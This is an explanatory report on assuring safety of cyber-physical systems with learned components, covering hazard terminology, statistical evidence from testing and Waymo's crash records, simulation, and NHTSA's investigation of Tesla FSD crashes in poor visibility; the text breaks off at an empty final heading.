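# Assurance of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: sensing, computation, control and human oversight

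## Cyber-physical systems, hazards and assurance

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and act on a physical process in a continuous feedback loop. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, factory robots, many medical devices and the control systems of industrial plants. For decades engineers wrote the software in such machines as explicit rules. Many of the machines now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and somebody has to justify the claim that the result is safe enough to run near people. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a stated claim about a system holds. Most of the field's vocabulary is older than machine learning, and several terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

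### The feedback loop and its four layers

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, that has to hold a height of 10 metres. A filter turns noisy barometer readings into an estimate of height. The controller has only this estimate, not the true height, so it compares the estimate with 10 metres and adjusts the throttle. The rotors then change the drone's real height, as may a gust of wind, and the barometer takes a new reading and the cycle repeats. If the filter is poor or the control settings are badly chosen, the drone swings above and below 10 metres without settling.

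Errors become more dangerous at the last step of the loop, when a command becomes physical motion. If an image model in a chatbot outputs "empty road" for a picture with a person in it, a reader would have to believe the output and act on it before anyone got hurt. In a car, the same output means that no brake command follows, and there may be nobody to notice the error before the car acts on it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles with learned software, argues that the same perception model can be benign on its own and hazardous once it drives actuators (motors, brakes, valves). It adds that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before any correction arrives, and that physical actions are typically irreversible. Screening the words of an instruction doesn't help much, because a harmless sentence such as "Pass me the pan" can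 lead to a dangerous movement if the pan is full of hot oil.

In this report, a layer is one of four parts of the loop: sensing, computation, control and human oversight. Sensing covers the sensors and the interpretation of their readings, which produces an estimate of the state of the world. Computation covers the programs, learned or hand-written, and the processors that run them, which must deliver correct outputs on time. Control covers choosing a physical action and issuing the commands that carry it out. Human oversight covers the people who watch the system and can step in, such as a driver, a plant operator or a remote assistant. Some components belong to two layers. For example, the accuracy of a neural network that detects pedestrians belongs to sensing, while its properties as a program and its running time on a chip belong to computation.

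Other authors divide the loop differently. Khan and colleagues use five layers, with communication and actuation as separate layers. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) uses seven, from physical processes at the bottom to human supervision at the top, with organisational governance beside them. Feng and colleagues also use four, but theirs run from the physical interface through middleware and algorithms to cloud services, and they acknowledge that other decompositions are possible. The argument does not depend on the number of layers, and any of these schemes will do if it lets an engineer trace a failure from its origin to the harm it causes.

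### An illustration: a braking car

The following case is invented, and its numbers are round ones. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h). A person stands still in its lane, 30 m ahead. The car needs 0.5 s to detect the person and apply the brakes, and the brakes then slow it at a steady 6 m/s². During the half second the car covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m at full speed. Braking from a speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a further v²/(2a), here 18.75 m. The stopping distance is therefore

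15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 26.25 m,

which leaves a margin of 3.75 m.

The 30 m is an estimate from sensing, and the true distance may differ. The 0.5 s reaction time depends largely on computation, and the 6 m/s² deceleration depends on the control layer, the tyres and the road. The formula has no term for human oversight, and a person would have little time to intervene, since the car would cover the 30 m in two seconds if nothing slowed it. The 3.75 m margin is gone if the person ahead is that much closer than estimated, if the reaction takes 0.25 s longer, or if the brakes manage only 5 m/s². The three layers share this margin, so an engineer cannot allow each of them the full 3.75 m.

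### Hazard, risk, fault, error, failure

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some circumstances. In the illustration, the car is in a hazardous state whenever it is moving too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead. This is not yet an accident, because the person may step aside. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the word more narrowly, for a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. The wider definition lets engineers list the hazards first and argue afterwards about which are acceptable. Under either definition, hazard analysis is iterative. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, designers first try to remove fuel and sources of ignition. If that isn't enough, they add a suppression system, which can itself fail and so brings new hazards. An automatic emergency brake also brings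 new hazards, since it may brake hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, a definition that *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) takes from ISO/IEC Guide 51. A car that can't stop in time carries a high risk in a busy street at 15 m/s. The risk is lower at walking pace in a car park, because the impact would be lighter, and close to zero on a closed track with foam dummies.

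Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near-synonyms in everyday English. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or presumed cause of an error. For example, if a programmer types the wrong conversion constant for one mode of a car's camera, that is a fault, and it stays dormant until the camera enters that mode. If the distance in the car's memory then reads 36 m when a person is standing at 30 m, that is an error. If the car brakes too late as a result, it has failed. If a radar reading corrects the distance first, the error never affects the car's behaviour. Avižienis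 and colleagues note that many errors never cause a failure.

The 6 m discrepancy is also a perception error, which is a difference between the state of the world and the system's estimate of it. Perception errors can occur without a fault. A camera that works as designed may still give a wrong distance in fog, and this is a performance limit.

A system can also fail while doing what its designers specified, because the definition of failure includes cases where the specification described the function badly. This was partly what happened in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. Surve and colleagues recount that the taxi stopped, then began the pull-over manoeuvre it was programmed to perform after a collision, with the pedestrian still underneath. The car also lacked an adequate representation of where the pedestrian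 was.

### Safety, security and the limits of a specification

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Using the Guide 51 definition means someone has to state which risks are tolerable, which is awkward but useful. Under that definition, a car that very occasionally brakes for no reason and gives a passenger a sore neck may still count as safe.

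Security concerns protection against deliberate threats, and Avižienis and colleagues divide it into the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Zhao repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that safety is about harm the system does to its environment, while security is about harm the environment does to the system. The two often overlap. In Zhao's example, an attacker gets past the signature check on a wireless software update and installs a version that changes a perception threshold. This security breach also defeats a safety argument that had a mitigation for every hazard it listed. Feng and colleagues mention a case where the sensor data may not reveal whether a failure was an attack or an accident, because a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perceptual failure in a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser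 light.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether meeting it would keep people safe where the system will operate. Suppose the specification for the car in the illustration requires full braking to begin within 0.5 s when a person appears 30 m ahead. Engineers can verify this by timing the software. But on a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to about 35.6 m, so the car hits the person despite meeting its specification. Validation should have caught this problem, but it is harder than verification. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, whereas the assumptions about the environment that validation depends on are often the most fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort. In *Closing the gaps*, a report on the regulation of automated driving, Burton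 and McDermid (2023) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification expresses the "semantic gap". They expect this gap to grow as decisions move from people to machines, because human drivers use an understanding of context that nobody wrote down.

One way to reduce the problem is to restrict the machine to a operational design domain, the set of conditions (such as place, weather, speed and traffic) in which it is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, uses the definition from the driving-automation standard SAE J3016 and lists environment, geography, time of day and road characteristics among the typical restrictions. For the car in the illustration, the domain might be dry roads in daylight at up to 15 m/s. The wet road would then be outside the domain, so a person or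 a sensor would have to detect when it starts to rain.

### Assurance, and what resembles it

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a system meets, or will meet, a claim. A claim here is a true-or-false statement that limits some property, such as "On a dry road at up to 15 m/s, the car stops within 27 m of the point where a person comes into view." Engineers can collect evidence for or against a statement this specific, whereas "The car is safe" is too vague to count as a claim. They usually set out the claims, the evidence and the argument connecting them in a structured document called an assurance case.

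The definition in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses "sufficient" confidence instead of "justified" confidence, and extends the claim to the system's defined scope and whole lifecycle. The extension is useful because learned software and its surroundings both change after release. The change of adjective is more doubtful, because a manager with a deadline may find confidence sufficient even when it is poorly grounded.

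Testing supplies evidence for assurance but is easy to confuse with it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) concerns decision software for armed forces, but its distinctions also apply to cars and robots. Testing generates data about behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges the data against criteria. Someone outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the system, weighing that judgement together with need, cost and schedule. Assurance further requires an argument that the test results will hold in service. According to Richard and colleagues, evidence and claims without a sound argument connecting them create only the appearance of assurance. If the car in the illustration makes twenty runs at a foam dummy on a dry track in daylight and stops in time on every run, the data may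 be flawless, but a claim about people in dark coats at dusk still requires an explanation of why the dummy is a fair stand-in for them.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its rules. It may or may not draw on an assurance argument, but in road transport the two are becoming more closely linked. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules centre on a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and on the manufacturer's safety management system. A session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs records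 a co-chair of the working group telling the forum that the draft rules relied more on these two elements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Civil aviation is at an earlier stage with learned components. *GURU* (2026), a November paper on automating mission-critical engineering, lists the joint process standard of the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development.

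Conformity with a standard is narrower still, and what it shows depends on what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including leadership, planning, risk management and review. Surve and colleagues stress that an audit against it doesn't validate the technical safety of the organisation's machines. In their example of a fictitious fleet of autonomous vehicles, 89.9% of audit items conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming items reached the "High-assurance" category on a scale they devised. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. Because the fleet is fictitious and the scale is their own, these figures illustrate the gap between conformity and assurance but can't measure it for any real operator.

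### Why learned components strain the classical approach

For Bloomfield and Rushby, the central requirement of classical assurance is that engineers understand almost completely how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Because this is difficult, engineers keep the critical parts small and isolate them from everything else. They must then verify that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements (which Bloomfield and Rushby call "intent"), that the implementation matches the specification ("correctness"), and that any part of the implementation that no requirement called for has no unacceptable effect ("innocuity").

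A neural-network pedestrian detector has difficulty satisfying intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent requires a specification of what a person looks like in every posture, coat and light, but nobody has one, and developers use labelled pictures instead. Without that specification, there is nothing against which to check the network's correctness. Innocuity may be the hardest of the three to establish. Training sets millions or even billions of numerical weights, and no requirement accounts for any single one, so almost the whole implementation is the kind of material that innocuity was meant to cover.

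Burton and McDermid point out that older methods of safety analysis model a system whose behaviour is known and trace accidents to individual components that break. They can therefore overlook a neural network's failure to detect a person when every component is intact. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a field study, explains that a learned model generalises from examples, so its predictions always carry some probability of error.

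Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches and a range of positions between them. Engineers can trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they understand, or they can try to build up assurance in the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the first approach but concede that it is not enough on its own, because a car's protective system also has to detect other road users, which generally takes machine learning too. Some trust in a learned detector is therefore hard to avoid. Nobody can yet explain why the detector will recognise the next pedestrian, so much of the evidence comes from running it and counting its misses.

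## How much confidence testing and operating experience can give

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). A tester with a clean record can ask how large p could be before a record this clean had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The limit lies where

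e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. In the braking illustration, the car stopped for a foam dummy in all 20 runs. The limit is therefore about 15% (14% by the exact formula), so the record is compatible with a car that fails to stop for about one person in seven. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without failure.

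*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is better than the limit.

The derivation also depends on the runs being independent and the failure probability staying constant. Twenty runs on the same dry track in one afternoon are closer to a single trial repeated than to twenty independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles on the road are independent. The failure probability changes whenever the software or the surroundings do.

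Counting failures can be difficult too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a car's plan proceed or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that a failure log that doesn't separate these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Labelling each failure by kind takes some reconstruction of events, because if the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the outcome alone doesn't show that braking was necessary.

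### Aircraft and human drivers

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft and 340 years for a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby get 115,000 years because they use a looser criterion, that n failure-free hours give roughly a 50% chance of another n failure-free hours.

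According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western civil aviation authorities do not require a statistical argument about design faults and accept evidence that the developers followed high-quality practices. Britain's nuclear regulator wants statistical testing in addition to such evidence, but mostly for systems whose individual targets are less demanding because each system is one of several layers of defence.

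The numbers for road deaths are smaller but still large. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than the average American driver. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The requirement falls if the benchmark rate is higher. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for 2022 at 1.34 per 100 million miles, which would reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles.

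Matching the average driver may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby first consider a target of one death per billion miles, about ten times better than human drivers, and convert it to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 mph. The correct figure is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a sixteenth of the printed one, because a car at that speed covers 25 miles in an hour. They then say that the accepted target is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers and that this reaches the level required of commercial aircraft. The correction supports this claim, since it puts the two targets at 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, on either side of aviation's 10⁻⁹. With the printed figure, even the stricter target would fall short of the aviation level.

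### Using what was known before the test

The 3/n rule does not use anything the engineers knew before testing. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which the assessor updates with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for the death rate of a new car, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape.

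Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks for less. The assessor makes a limited statement, such as "I have confidence θ that the failure rate is below ε", and then uses whichever of the priors compatible with it gives the least favourable result. Say the claim to be supported is that the rate is no higher than p, where p is larger than ε. With no failures in the data, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest only just above p. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the claim are

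θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the assessor needs

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as p and a rate a hundred times lower as ε. If the assessor was already 90% confident that the vehicles meet the lower rate, 69 million miles without a death are enough, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If the prior confidence was only 10%, 476 million miles are needed. At a prior confidence of 95%, the formula gives zero miles, which is logically consistent but shows how much the result depends on where that confidence comes from.

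One death in the record sharply raises the mileage needed to support a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, to 3.88 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion. The first figure is higher because, once a death is recorded, the least favourable prior assigns the 90% probability to death rates near zero, and a death is strong evidence against such rates.

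A move to a new city or a new software version can also increase the miles needed. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim about another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is certain the second city is no more dangerous needs no new miles. An assessor who is 99% sure needs 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than for the first city because the 90% confidence applied only there, and the 80% is a weak substitute for it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more recent example, with a prior for both settings. In it, 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter can replace only about 120 in summer, although the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse.

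CBI also underlies the case for staged deployment, often called bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if engineers have strong prior confidence that a system contains no dangerous faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. A small first fleet might need assurance for only 10⁵ hours in its first year, which 10⁴ hours of testing could supply. The first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Bishop and colleagues formalise the idea as a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the risk of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. A growing fleet reaches this horizon sooner than one of constant size, so a regulator could use the calculation to cap growth.

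*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, objects that this approach exposes other road users to undue risk, even in the version that assumes a "probably perfect" system. It proposes expanding a fleet based on its safety case instead of its miles without incident. The objection has force. Someone who is 95% confident that a system has no faults is already at least 95% confident, before any testing, that it will never fail. If that initial judgement is wrong, the public shares the road with the system while the evidence accumulates.

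In the classical approach, prior confidence comes from understanding and verifying the design, which is difficult with learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with such components may be ineligible for CBI. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* likewise holds that driving software cannot be expected to be fault-free. An assessor could still have confidence in a low failure rate rather than a zero one, and Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car without using machine learning. But Bishop and colleagues reply that some hazards are hard for a monitor to detect, and that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the particular car it watches. Prior judgements can be badly wrong even for conventional systems, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*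 (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. For a car that depends on a learned detector, 90% prior confidence in a death rate one-hundredth of the human rate looks hard to defend. With a weak prior, CBI requires more miles than the simple rule does.

### The crash records of driverless fleets

The distances that seemed out of reach in 2016 no longer are. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's public data page, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

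| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious category contains only about three Waymo crashes, where the human rate would imply 58. A count this small could easily vary by chance, and its exact 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is right, that interval corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, there were about 183, where the human rate would imply 1,024, and the interval for the reduction is narrower, roughly 79% to 85%.

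These intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which make up 32% of injury crashes by a federal estimate. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place, and it does not adjust the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries for under-reporting.

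The advantage varies widely by crash type. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. The figures are 72 and 2 for single-vehicle injury crashes, and 93 and 7 for injury crashes with pedestrians. The gap is much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 169 and 88. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot give a crash rate, but its results are consistent with these figures for intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

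In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the description of each crash that driverless-car companies had reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the human rate is treated as exact, the statistical uncertainty in a count of 64 crashes puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but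 were rear-ended only 40% less often, which may explain why rear-end crashes stand out in Waymo's own data.

The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable.

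IIHS criticizes the data more than the cars. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for its competitors. Reading every crash description by hand will also become impossible as fleets grow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two further limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often travel empty, which lowers the injury count.

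Waymo responds to the point about empty cars that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, inside or outside its vehicle, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. This is a good reply because airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Its only response about freeways is that it has too few miles there for a comparison.

Another criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo responds that it aims to measure the effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, makes a somewhat stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the study's finding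 that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. This only partly answers the criticism, because people who drive newer cars are not necessarily careful drivers.

The figures also pool many software releases. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by release would weaken the statistics, which is true, but the pooled rate does not establish how safe the latest release is. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in a safety case, which it completes before a release. It uses the crash record as a check afterwards and does not present the comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough.

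The driving record so far provides little evidence about deaths. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", which fits the figures for serious injuries but not those for crashes with any injury, where the ratio is under six. Neither figure is a death rate. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would barely support the claim that Waymo's cars kill no more often than human drivers do. With one death, the distance needed to support that claim rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to publish a separate figure for deaths. The large fall in serious injuries is encouraging, but inferring a similar fall in deaths requires assuming that the proportion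 of severe crashes that are fatal is about the same for machines as for human drivers.

### Simulation and rare scenarios

Simulated miles are easy to accumulate. Zhao and colleagues note that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion of them by 2020, about 36 times the distance Kalra and Paddock called for. That total would have come close to settling the question if a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one. Zhao and colleagues treat simulation as only one source of the prior confidence that an assessor brings to the road test.

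Most miles are uneventful, so simulation is more useful when testers generate rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road. To correct for the difference, this method, known as importance sampling, gives each run a weight equal to the probability of its situation on the road divided by its probability in the simulator.

The braking illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how this method reduces the number of runs needed. The car needs 26.25 m to stop. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a person steps out closer than that, and usually gets out of the way in time. The simulator makes these close encounters happen in half of all runs, so each has a weight of 1/5,000. In 10,000 runs there are 5,000 close encounters, and the car hits the person in 300 of them. The estimated collision rate is 300 × (1/5,000)/10,000, or six per million encounters. If the testers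 had sampled ordinary encounters instead, they would have needed 50 million runs to see 300 collisions.

The estimate depends on how often close encounters happen on real roads and how faithfully the simulator reproduces them, and the simulator cannot supply either. If the frequency is three in 10,000 rather than one, the true collision rate is three times the estimate, and more runs will not expose the error. The simulated brakes may also grip better than real ones in the wet, or the camera images may be cleaner, so that the detector finds people sooner. Salako and Muhammad observe that these accelerated methods typically require validated simulation models. Validation is hardest for the events of interest because real examples are rare. If comparisons with a test track show only that simulator and road agree to within one collision per 1,000 encounters, no number of runs can support a claim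 of six per million.

Testers can avoid some guesswork about frequency by starting from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is relevant evidence about deaths, which the road record cannot yet supply. But other people would have reacted to the software's different behaviour, and testers have to model those reactions. Human crashes are also a poor source of accidents peculiar to machines, such as the Cruise taxi's programmed pull-over with a pedestrian underneath.

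## Sensing: performance limits and bounds on perception error

In the braking illustration, the car estimates that a person is standing 30 m ahead. That estimate can be wrong because a part has broken (such as a loose camera cable), because intact parts have reached a performance limit (as in fog), or because somebody has tampered with the scene or the signal. All three causes may produce the same 6 m perception error, but the methods that find broken parts are poor at finding performance limits, and methods for finding either don't deal well with an attacker.

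### Faults, performance limits and deception

In classical fault analysis, engineers list a system's parts and ask how each can fail, what would follow, and how the system could detect the failure. A camera can lose power, freeze on one image or send corrupted data, and simple checks catch most such faults. For example, a frame counter that stops advancing reveals a frozen image. The car industry's standard for this work is ISO 26262. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, give the failure rate permitted at the standard's strictest level as 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running.

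A camera could meet that target and still miss a pedestrian in fog. The power stays on, the frame counter advances and the data arrive intact, so every check passes, but fog scatters light on its way from the pedestrian to the lens. This multiplies the pedestrian's contrast with the background by about e^(−3d/V), where d is the distance and V is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast is left. If the visibility is 60 m, a person 30 m away has 22% of their clear-air contrast, and a person 50 m away has 8%. Airborne dust has much the same effect. Glare from a low sun drives some pixels to their maximum and adds unwanted light to the image by scattering inside the lens. A network trained mostly on clear images may also handle the remaining contrast badly.

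ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard. Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun over a wet road, that can make an intact system behave dangerously. They then try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones. The search for unknown scenarios has no natural end because a list of conditions, unlike a parts list, is never complete.

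Whether a problem is a fault or a performance limit can depend on the design. If a car cannot clean its cameras, mud on a lens exposes a performance limit. Waymo (2026) describes cameras with built-in cleaning for raindrops, grime and ice. If a lens on such a car stays dirty, the cleaner may have broken, which is a fault.

Deception differs from both because an attacker chooses the input. Ranjbar and colleagues give the example of doctored road signs that lead a car into dangerous decisions. An attacker may also interfere with a sensor directly, or break into the vehicle's internal network and falsify readings before they reach the computer. A remote attack on an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee gave outsiders control of critical functions. Unlike fog, an attacker looks for a detector's weaknesses. Accuracy on ordinary signs is therefore no guide to this risk, because a detector that reads 99.9%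 of them correctly may still fail on every sign designed to fool it.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. It detects the road ahead with cameras alone. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

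On 18 March 2026 the agency moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis (EA26002). The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. It also lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

The alleged defect changed from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, in the 2024 document, to a failure to detect that the system's own performance had degraded and to warn the driver, in the 2026 document. The newer wording is more useful for assurance because every camera has some limit in fog, and a supervising driver can compensate only if they know the system has reached that limit.

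In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until just before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation detector the next day. In the document that closed the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA wrote that Tesla estimated the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. At the time, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

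NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, adds that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had defeated the system. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, which excludes rain that the wipers can handle and darkness that the headlights can. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver, and how often its detection software is right and wrong. An assurance case for FSD in fog would need this information too. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

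The nine crashes do not give a crash rate, because NHTSA gives no mileage for FSD in poor visibility. Human drivers crash in fog too, so without a rate it is unclear from the file whether FSD does worse than they do. In its letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so the rate in fog would still be unknown. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

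The crashes illustrate why it is hard for a camera system to detect its own degradation. A picture of thick fog hiding a car looks much like a picture of thick fog over an empty road, and the detector outputs "no vehicle" for both. To tell them apart in time, the software has to estimate how far away it could detect a vehicle or person if one were there.

The braking illustration shows why such an estimate is useful. Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the car can detect a person from 30 m to 20 m. At 15 m/s, the car covers 7.5 m before the brakes act, which leaves 12.5 m for braking, and it hits the person at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). If the car measured its detection range and slowed to 12.7 m/s (46 km/h), it could just stop in time.

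### Tesla's case for cameras alone

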